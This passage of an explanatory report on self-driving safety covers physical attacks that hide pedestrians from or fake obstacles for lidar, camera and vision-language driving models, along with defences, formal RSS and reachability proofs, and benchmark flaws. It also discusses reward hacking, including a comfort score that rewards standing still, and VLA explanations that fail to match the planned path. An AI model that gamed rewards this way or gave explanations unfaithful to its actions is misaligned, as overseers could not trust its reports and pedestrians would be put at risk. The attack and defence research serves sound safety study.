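| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to brake, or 28 metres with a half-second delay. The attack on the Horizon therefore hid the pedestrian until it was too late to stop. The AT128 results are less clear. If "success" means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack's 50% success rate at 20 to 30 metres is no higher than the 51% miss rate without an attack. The effect is easier to see at 30 to 40 metres, where the miss rate rose from 47% to 87%.

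A person drove the car in these high-speed tests. To test the whole system, the researchers used a small vehicle driven by Autoware. It stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when attacked. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there throughout the attack.

Sato and colleagues expect similar results at higher speeds, which is plausible, but they have not shown this for software in control of a car. In this test, Autoware detected objects with lidar alone, so the crash gives little information about a robotaxi that also relies on cameras and radar. The attack also needs expensive equipment and a straight, flat road.

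### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Instead of minimising the error on ordinary images, developers choose the model's weights θ to

minimise E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)] with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In adversarial training, the inner step finds a harmful change to each image, and the outer step teaches the model to resist it. If the inner step takes ten iterations, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training. The model also often becomes less accurate on ordinary images. Adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of change it uses, so a model that resists small pixel changes may still misread a sign with a large sticker.

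Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. In one method, randomised smoothing, the model classifies many copies of an image with random noise and takes the most common answer. If p is the probability of that answer on a noisy copy and σ is the strength of the noise, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

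where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and p is above one half. In practice, developers estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of complete certainty.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. For an image with 30,000 values, that allows a change to every value of less than half a brightness level out of 255. Now suppose a sticker covers 5% of the image and changes each value there by 0.5. The size of this change is

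0.5 × √1,500 ≈ 19

which is about 60 times the certified limit. The guarantee is valid, but it does not cover the sticker. It is also slow to compute, since 1,000 noisy copies of each frame at ten frames per second mean 10,000 runs of the model every second. Some methods certify resistance to patches instead, but only up to a chosen size.

Consistency checks look for physically implausible changes. If a car's estimated position jumps sideways by 4.2 metres in a tenth of a second, that implies a sideways speed of about 150 km/h. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, would register no such movement. Nagata and colleagues use this kind of comparison to detect false lidar returns and reduce the resulting position error. A slow attack is harder to detect because inertial estimates also drift without an attack. A false drift of 10 centimetres per second reaches 4.2 metres in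 42 seconds. As with the monitors for missed objects, a stricter threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

Redundancy can force an attacker to deceive more than one source. If each of three sensors independently gave a wrong answer 10% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But an attacker can target two sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object that both camera and lidar software miss, and an attack on lidar alone that dominates the combined result.

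Better sensors also help, within limits. Sato and colleagues consider newer lidars essential, but manufacturers added pulse fingerprinting and random timing to stop lidars from interfering with each other, not to stop attackers. More elaborate fingerprints would need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes or reduce the lidar's range. A simpler precaution is for the car to slow down when it detects the unusual pattern of points that a laser attack creates, which works even if the software cannot tell what the attacker is hiding.

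### How urgent is the threat?

People in the industry tend to see the danger as manageable. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) asked them about an attack on a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text. Printed commands such as "Proceed" misled the model in 81.8% of simulated driving tests. Rafay Baloch, founder of the security firm RedSec Labs, called the finding "a wake-up call, not a crisis". Mobileye, which makes driving systems, said the attack would be a concern only if such a model did all the sensing and control. Mobileye's own system uses several models and separate safety checks, and can give less weight to a new sign that other cars have ignored.

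The lack of recorded attacks supports this view. So does the effort many attacks require, since someone who only wants to cause a crash can throw a rock. Sato and colleagues reply that attacking the sensors has a different appeal, because it can discredit the technology itself.

Cars in a fleet also share weaknesses in a way human drivers do not. A misleading billboard might confuse one driver in a thousand, but it could stop every robotaxi of the same model that passes. Once the company understood the problem, it could correct the software in all of them with one update, but a weakness in the lidar hardware could take much longer to fix. The absence of past attacks is weak evidence about the future because driverless fleets are still new and growing.

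Attacks that make a car stop needlessly are probably a more immediate danger than attacks that hide pedestrians from it. Fake signs have already worked on production cars. A false obstacle may need to appear for only a few frames to cause hard braking, whereas an attacker hiding a person must keep them hidden until the car is too close to stop in time. On a fast road, a sudden stop can cause a serious rear-end collision.

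## Can safe driving be proved mathematically?

A mathematical proof can show that a car will not hit the vehicle ahead, or will not be to blame for a collision, given assumptions about how quickly the car reacts, how hard each vehicle can brake, what the sensors detect and what other road users do. Researchers have proved such results for simple driving rules. They cannot yet prove that a neural network will recognise every pedestrian, so the weakest assumption is usually that the car detects its surroundings correctly.

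### What a proof covers

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes a safety rule as a condition paired with a response. The car can check the condition immediately, for example by measuring a gap. If the condition holds and the car carries out the response, such as braking, a theorem guarantees that no collision follows.

No rule can prevent every collision. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles on all sides, has no escape if they close in. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, set a different goal, which is that the car should never cause a collision. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

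- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

They prove that if all road users followed the formal version of these rules, there would be no collisions. The proof covers only driving decisions, not failed brakes or software bugs, which are left to standards such as ISO 26262.

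### The following-distance rule

Two cars are driving in the same lane, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time, and a the rear car's greatest acceleration. Let b_r be the braking that the rear car can guarantee, and b_f the hardest braking expected of the front car.

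During the response time, the rear car travels v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r to stop. The front car travels v_f²/2b_f before it stops. The smallest safe gap is the difference between the two cars' total distances:

d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and guarantees braking of 4 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². Then

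d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

which is about two seconds of driving. The table shows how the gap changes with the braking assumptions. The wet-road values are illustrative.

| Situation | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| Wet road, both cars lose a quarter of their braking | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 50.4 m |
| Wet road, but the front car finds a dry patch | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.8 m |
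| Dry road, rear car guarantees harder braking | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |

Rain increases the gap the rear car needs even when it affects both cars equally, because the rear car already has the longer braking distance. If both cars lost a quarter of their braking ability and the rear car kept its dry-road gap of 40.4 metres, it could hit the front car at about 28 km/h.

The formula covers a single emergency, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to extend it to a whole journey. The car starts with a safe gap. If the gap shrinks to the limit, the car responds, and the formula guarantees enough room until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe, so the same argument applies to the next emergency.

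The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop. That is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, as the proof requires. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined cases where the rear car brakes harder, such as a car with good brakes following a lorry with poor ones. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front vehicle at 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the rear car closes in by 1.9 metres before its better brakes take effect. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

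Even a short proof can contain mistakes. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small error in the original derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gave a computer-checked proof of the rule for braking and accelerating, and extended it to working code. Checking the proof by computer makes an error in the algebra unlikely, but it cannot establish the actual road conditions, such as whether a particular road is wet.

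### Reachability analysis

RSS needs a separate rule for each kind of situation, and Hasuo considers the number of situations huge. Reachability analysis instead calculates, while the car is driving, every place that each road user could occupy over the next few seconds. If R_k is the set of possible states at step k, the next set is

R_{k+1} = {f(x, u) : x ∈ R_k, u ∈ U}

where x is a state, such as a position and speed, U contains every action u that the road user might take, and f gives the resulting state. The car's plan is safe if the space it will occupy never overlaps with the space that anyone else could occupy at the same time.

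The set of positions that another vehicle could reach grows quickly with time. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s² will be between 16 and 24 metres further on after one second, and between 24 and 56 metres after two. Planning many seconds ahead would therefore leave the car almost nowhere to go. The usual solution is to check a short plan and always keep a verified fallback ready, such as braking to a stop in a safe place. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* uses this method to guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others obey the traffic rules.

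*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the approach in test drives with a real car. Computing speed was long a problem, and the roboticist Christian Pek judged existing methods too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), each check took an average of 0.033 seconds on a desktop computer.

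Lin and colleagues used reachability analysis to check manoeuvres proposed by a language model. In one simulated scene, the user asked the car to drive faster, and the model first proposed accelerating and moving right. The check rejected this because the car would have had no collision-free state after 2.4 seconds. The table gives results from 30 runs on a busy simulated four-lane motorway. DiLu is an earlier language-model driver without a formal check.

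| Check on the car's plan | Runs without a collision | Average distance in those runs | Time steps with fallback braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DiLu) | 53.3% | 94.8 m | – |
| Others' most likely movements | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| Most likely movements and traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| All possible movements | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| All possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

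Considering all possible movements prevented every collision and shortened the distance travelled only slightly. Adding traffic rules shortened it more, partly because many runs began with the cars too close together, so the car had to brake to restore a legal gap. The simulator also gave the car perfect information about the other vehicles, which no real sensor does.

Exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute, so Lin and colleagues use slightly larger ones. Larger sets are cautious for other vehicles, but they can include movements that the car itself cannot make. A planner still has to find a path that the car can drive, and the fallback has to be available if it finds none.

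### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state of the car. The number is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller may choose any action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the car can never leave.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at distance D. A simple choice is

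h = D − v²/2b

which is the distance that would remain after braking at the guaranteed rate b. If v is 20 m/s, b is 4 m/s², α is 0.5 per second and the response is immediate, the condition gives the following limits.

| Distance to obstacle | h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 60 m | Accelerate at up to 2 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | Hold its speed, but not accelerate |
| 70 m | 20 m | Brake at 2 m/s² or harder |
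| 50 m | 0 m | Brake at 4 m/s² |

Under the RSS rule, the car need not respond until the gap reaches its limit, whereas this condition slows the car gradually. It is hard to find a function for which a permitted action always exists. If rain reduces the available braking to 3 m/s², the car at 50 metres cannot brake as hard as the last row requires, and the guarantee fails.

### What neural-network verification can cover

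The methods above assume that the positions of other road users are known. In most cars, a neural network estimates those positions, so a complete proof would have to cover the network too. Neural-network verification tries to prove that for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) lies in an acceptable set Y.

One technique calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose part of a network computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so one calculation proves that it is positive for infinitely many inputs. But in a deep network, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful. An exact method may have to consider whether each neuron is on or off, and 300 neurons allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

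These methods work best for small networks with a few well-defined inputs, such as a controller that receives a speed and a distance. For image networks, they can certify robustness only to small changes in one particular picture.

The main obstacle to a proof is that nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and more computing power would not change that. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) identifies modelling sensor data as a fundamental challenge for formal methods. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in 2024 that formal safety proofs "cannot be expected at this stage" for complex AI systems, and questioned whether a general proof was a sensible goal.

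*Statistical-Symbolic Verification* combines a statistical estimate of perception errors with a proof about the rest of the system. In the simplest version, called conformal prediction, engineers measure the network's error in, say, 999 test cases and sort the results. The error in a new case will then be no larger than the 990th smallest with at least 99% probability. If that 990th error is 1.2 metres, the car can add 1.2 metres to its following distance. Errors often depend on the situation, such as the distance to an object, so using separate bounds for different situations avoids needless caution.

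The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and a distribution shift can invalidate it. Even a 1% chance of exceeding the bound is large for a car that makes ten estimates a second.

### When the car misjudges the road

Even a small perception error can undermine a proof of safety. If a car overestimates the gap ahead by 10%, a measured gap of 40.4 metres is really 36.7 metres, and in the worst case the car hits the vehicle in front at about 20 km/h. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, its calculation leaves the pedestrian out.

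Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this objection and proposed detecting every object with at least two independent sensing systems, so that both must fail before the car makes a dangerous mistake. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one death per billion hours. The argument depends heavily on the systems failing independently, but bad weather can make them fail together.

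Recent research builds the uncertainty into the safety rule. *VLM-CASE* (2026) limits the car's assumed braking to what the road's friction allows and adds a margin to the RSS distance:

Δ = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

The variable o measures how well the car can see ahead, from 0 to 1, and d₀, τ and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. In perfect visibility the margin is zero. With d₀ = 5 metres, τ = 1 second, α = 1 and o = 0.6, a car at 20 m/s would keep an extra 10 metres. Keeping extra distance in fog is sensible, but a vision-language model judges the conditions, so the distance is only as reliable as that model.

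A wider margin does not help with an object that the car has not detected. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) addresses this problem for robots in general. Earlier barrier functions allowed for errors in the robot's measured state, and this method also limits the robot's speed based on the probability of detecting a hazard at each distance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly treats both detection distance and braking delays as uncertain. Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) addresses the related problem of delayed observations by extending "shields", which override unsafe actions, and tests them in a driving simulator.

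These methods make the assumptions more realistic, but their conclusions are probable rather than certain. That tradeoff seems reasonable, because a proof that assumes perfect sensors doesn't apply to any real car.

### When others break the assumed limits

The front car may also stop faster than the rule assumes. Koopman and colleagues list better tyres, upgraded brakes and a boulder falling onto the road as possible causes. If the front car hit the boulder and stopped instantly, the rear car in the example would need a gap of 65.4 metres instead of 40.4. With the shorter gap and its guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², it would hit the front car at about 51 km/h. On a dry road it could probably brake harder and avoid the crash, but the proof does not guarantee this.

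The front car might instead swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. RSS lets the rear car assume that the front car has kept a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a crash in this situation may have no clearly responsible party.

Developers could protect against all these cases by assuming the worst, but the car would then be hard to use. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap required between two cars travelling at 25 m/s. It was 40.5 metres when both cars had good grip, and 695 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car was not. Other drivers would not tolerate a car that left a 695-metre gap on a warm day just in case.

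Even moderate caution reduces the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 4.5 metres long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane with gaps of 40.4 metres can carry about 1,600 cars an hour. The wet-road gap of 50.4 metres reduces this to about 1,300. Supporters reply that automated cars can respond faster and brake more effectively than people. With guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road, the same lane could carry about 2,700 cars an hour. *Vision Zero* (2019), which sets out Mobileye's case on traffic flow, describes RSS as a way to permit agile driving without blocking the road. The claim is plausible on dry roads, but the benefit depends on brakes and tyres that reliably achieve 6 m/s².

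Koopman and colleagues, whose research Intel supported while it owned Mobileye, suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many smaller sets of conditions, each with its own proven following distance. A car would use a short distance on a flat, dry motorway and a much longer one near a bridge in freezing weather. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised its conditions correctly, which engineers can test separately. Sudden ice may still leave the car no time to switch to a longer distance.

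### Blame and harm

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is weaker than it sounds, because RSS also defines what counts as causing an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may continue at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A human driver who saw a small child at the kerb would probably slow down, even on green.

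The same problem arises beside the parked vans. RSS requires a car to allow for hidden people, but only for those who move at a reasonable speed. If the developer assumes that nobody will step out, the car may pass at 50 km/h and be blameless when it hits someone, whereas it has to slow down if the developer assumes that people may walk out at any moment. The proof is valid under either assumption, but the number of injuries could be very different.

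Supporters can fairly reply that the fifth rule still requires the car to prevent a crash caused by someone else, if it can. This may mean swerving across a lane line, according to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page. Supporters can also fairly point out that human drivers make assumptions about hidden people, since traffic would stop if everyone expected a child behind every parked car. Koopman and colleagues suggest adjusting the assumption to the evidence, so that a car drives faster at night than when children are nearby, and slows to a crawl when a ball rolls into the road.

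Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values in the model. This is better than leaving them to each manufacturer, because the assumed speed of a pedestrian determines how much risk falls on people outside the car.

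## Does replacing separate modules with one learned model make safety harder to assure?

Replacing separate modules with one learned model makes safety harder to assure, because engineers have fewer intermediate results to test and retraining can change the whole system's behaviour. The learned model may still drive better, since it can pick up on details that hand-written software ignores. Waymo and Nvidia therefore combine a large learned model with a separate safety check, which protects only against dangers it can detect. Some newer models also explain their decisions in text, but in 2026 tests the text often had little influence on the planned path.

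### Three designs

In a modular system, each stage passes an explicit result, such as a list of objects, to the next. An end-to-end driving model instead passes on learned numbers, which people may not be able to interpret. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end model that can also interpret and generate text.

| | Modular system | End-to-end driving model | VLA model |
|---|---|---|---|
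| Takes in | Sensor data and usually a detailed map | Sensor data, recent motion and a route signal | Camera images, recent motion and sometimes instructions in text |
| Produces | Objects, predicted movements, a path and control commands | A path or control commands | A path and a text explanation |
| Open to inspection | The result of every stage | The path, and any intermediate results the developer adds | The path and the text |

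If a car with separate modules hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, engineers can check whether the detector missed the person, the prediction was wrong or the planner chose too high a speed. With a pure end-to-end model, they have only the sensor data and the path the model produced.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a typical vision-language-action (VLA) model. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a short explanation, and plans the car's next 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart. In road tests, this took 99 milliseconds.

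### What developers say they build

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained as a whole but also outputs explicit objects and road features. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even if the lane is clear. A separate layer then checks the planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that vision-language models react too slowly to steer and brake the car directly, and judge space too poorly to work alone.

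Tesla favours a single network. It considers separate perception, prediction and planning modules cumbersome and limiting, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), which reports on a post by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI. The news site Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools for inspecting its network, including one that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions within milliseconds.

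Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, says its software does not rely on deterministic, map-based systems, according to The Robot Report. A funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan describes Wayve as having a "safety-by-design architecture", but that phrase does not specify what, if anything, checks the learned model.

Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes NVIDIA software that runs an end-to-end model in parallel with a "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it assists a human driver. For its newest VLA model, Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA recommends using the large version in the cloud to train smaller models for cars.

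### Imitation and its compounding errors

Driving models usually learn first by imitation. Developers take recorded situations s and adjust the model so that its action π(s) comes close to the human driver's action a, for example by minimising

E[‖π(s) − a‖²]

where E is the average over the recordings. These recordings cover the situations that human drivers got into, which rarely include drifting towards a parked van. Suppose the model steers the car one degree off course at 50 km/h. After three seconds the car is 0.7 metres from its intended line, in a position that the training data hardly covers, so the next error is likely to be larger.

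Such errors can add up quickly. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Over 20 seconds, it would average 0.2 errors if each error left later decisions unaffected. If the first error caused every later decision to be wrong, it would average about 19.

One remedy is to expose the model to the results of its own mistakes during training. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model in simulators built from real driving data. In one version, a second learned model generated what the car would see after each action.

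### Reinforcement learning and badly chosen rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model drives in simulation and receives a reward r at each step t. Training then increases the expected total

E[Σ γᵗ r_t]

where γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Waymo trains its driving model this way, with another model, the Critic, evaluating its behaviour.

The reward for Alpamayo-R1 has three parts. A large language model scores the driving model's explanation from 0 to 5, and a rule-based program checks whether the explanation matches the driving model's path. The third part penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path, so the driving model is still trained partly to imitate people.

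A model can score well on its reward while driving in a way nobody wanted. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn of this "reward hacking" in AI agents generally. Suppose a car's reward gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian. The model would then raise its expected score by taking a 0.9% risk of hitting a pedestrian to advance ten metres.

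A scoring error in Bench2Drive shows how easily this could happen. Bench2Drive is a widely used test of end-to-end models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that its comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The score is the share of one-second segments without harsh movement, so a car that drives harshly for 10 seconds, smoothly for 10 and then stands still for 80 scores 90%.

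Across eight models, the correlation between this score and time spent stationary was 0.97. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected several programming errors and scored comfort per metre driven, which reduced the correlation to 0.06. Bench2Drive uses the score only for evaluation, but a model trained to maximise it would learn to stop.

### Why open-loop scores can mislead

An open-loop test replays a recording and compares the model's plan with what the recorded driver did. The next image comes from the recorded car's position, whatever the model planned. A closed-loop test carries out the plan, so the model has to respond to the situation its plan created.

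*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree. An open-loop test never puts the car in the situations its own errors would create, and it often penalises reasonable alternatives, such as waiting behind a parked van when the recorded driver went round it. Other road users in the test usually do not react to the car. A closed-loop result also depends on details such as the software that turns a path into steering.

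*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven models. UniAD, an end-to-end research model, had the smallest average distance from the recorded path, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 metres, and the best driving score, 65.89. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the seven pairs in its table give about −0.14. Neither figure indicates a reliable relationship.

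Better open-loop measures help. NAVSIM, another benchmark, combines several scores:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

The combined score covers at-fault collision avoidance (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). Across eight models, its rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone but only 0.45 for collision avoidance, partly because all eight models' collision-avoidance scores were between 97.8 and 99.5.

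SafeDrive was an exception. It had the best collision score but came third in the NAVSIM ranking and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the closed-loop result to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, most of the driving scores they compared come from a version of the test that measures slow driving separately.

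Open-loop scores are more useful for comparing versions of the same design than different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures as the company scaled up a model and its training, but not across different architectures.

### What closed-loop benchmarks found

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes, each built around a difficult situation. The score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a factor for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. In one version of the test, driving too slowly also multiplies the score by 0.7. In that version, a car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while one that completes it with two penalties for slow driving scores 49. The driving score alone therefore doesn't measure safety.

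DiffRefiner has the highest success rate that Wang and colleagues list, at 71.4%, compared with 16.4% for UniAD. It still failed more than a quarter of the routes, although these routes are much harder than ordinary driving.

Some scores also reflect the test software. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's controller often replaced a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios, it did this in more than half of all frames. They removed this override for UniAD and VAD, another research model, on a set of ten routes. They then also corrected the spacing of the route points to match the training data. For comparison, they tested a "blind" car that ignored its sensors, drove at 18 km/h and steered towards the route points.

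| Model | Original score | Without steering help | With corrected route points too | Routes completed successfully: original, then final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 | 3, then 1 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 | 3, then 3 |
| Blind car | 48.57 | – | – | 2 |

Under the original rules, both models scored less than five points above a car that could not see. Ten routes are too few for a precise ranking, but the drop in UniAD's score is large and suggests that much of the model's apparent ability came from the controller.

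Nvidia tested Alpamayo-R1 in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. The car left the road in 11% of 75 difficult 20-second scenarios, compared with 17% for a similar model that did not generate explanations. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario that is smaller than the error margins of 2 to 3 percentage points, though Nvidia describes it as a 25% reduction. The test was only partly closed-loop because other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

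### Do the explanations match the driving?

Text explanations could make up for some of the lost intermediate results, but only if they reflect what determines the path the model plans. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language-action (VLA) models. They edited the text each model had written, kept the images the same and let the model plan again. One edit changed "nudge left" around a truck on the right to "nudge right" around a truck on the left.

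The table shows how far each edit moved the planned path on average, in metres, after subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For scale, Manalu and colleagues also blanked the camera images.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
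| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to the meaning, but its largest response was only a fifth as large as the effect of blanking the cameras.

A weak response to text is sometimes correct. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, it should not affect how the car drives. A model that followed such text would also be easier to manipulate. But the less the text affects a model's driving, the less it can explain that driving.

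The unedited outputs often conflicted too. When Alpamayo-1.5's text gave a direction, left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This measure is crude, because a car that moves left around a van on a road that bends right may still end up on the right. But the typical end points for "left" and "right" differed by only one centimetre, so the stated direction was almost no help in predicting where the car would go.

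Nvidia had reported that reinforcement learning improved the match between text and path by 37% in a small version of Alpamayo-R1, but it measured the match with the same metric it had used as the reward. The later Alpamayo-1.5 did poorly on the independent test even though it was also trained with reinforcement learning.

AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes on the same dataset, but replacing its decision with one from another scene hardly changed the path. Both the text and the path may reflect the driving instruction the model receives. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robots, similarly argues that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

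The models did better at basing their text on the images. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed 425 objects that three of the models had given as reasons for their actions. The new text never treated a removed object as still present. But the path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text switched from nudging right to nudging left, but the path stayed about the same.

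This experiment does not establish that a model's explanations include every object that matters. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1's explanation of one scene omitted construction barriers and described normal driving. Alpamayo 2 Super, which Manalu and colleagues did not test, ranks first of nearly 40 models on LingoQA, a test of answers about driving scenes. Nvidia says the model's explanations support safety validation, but good answers about a scene are not evidence that the model's planned path depends on them.

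### The case for each design

Supporters of learned systems argue that hand-written interfaces between modules discard useful information. If a detector's confidence in a half-hidden pedestrian falls just below the threshold, a modular system's planner may receive no information about the pedestrian. An end-to-end model can pass on this weak evidence and slow the car slightly.

It is also hard to write rules for every judgement. In *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy gives examples such as whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and whether an animal intends to cross. Elluswamy argues that a model trained on human driving learns human values. Such a model could also learn human habits such as speeding, unless developers filter the data or penalise such behaviour.

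Learned systems may adapt to new places more easily. Slides by Wayve describe hands-off driving in 90 cities within three months, 14% of which were not in the training data. This is good evidence that the system can operate in unfamiliar cities, but hands-off driving is a much easier test than driving with nobody in the car.

The main advantage of modules is that engineers can trace a safety requirement to a particular component, such as the sign detector in Hawkins's stop-sign example. With a pure end-to-end model, engineers have to measure whether the whole car stops, which takes more scenarios and reveals less about the cause of a failure. Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet certify black-box networks as safe.

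Modular systems have their own problems, though. Waymo says its early collection of specialised models, which it calls "modular spaghetti", became unmaintainable at scale, and it now prefers fewer, larger models. It still objects to a single model without explicit intermediate results or an independent check.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Waymo has more experience of driverless operation than most rivals, but Axios notes that the standards it wants for the industry would also protect its lead. Thirumalai's claim is informed but unproven, because no public comparison has tested both designs under the same conditions.

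### A learned planner with an independent check

In a compromise design, the learned model proposes a path and a separate checker tests it against rules, such as a minimum following distance. If the path breaks a rule, the car uses another path or brakes. Checking one path is much simpler than driving, so engineers can examine the checker more thoroughly than the learned model.

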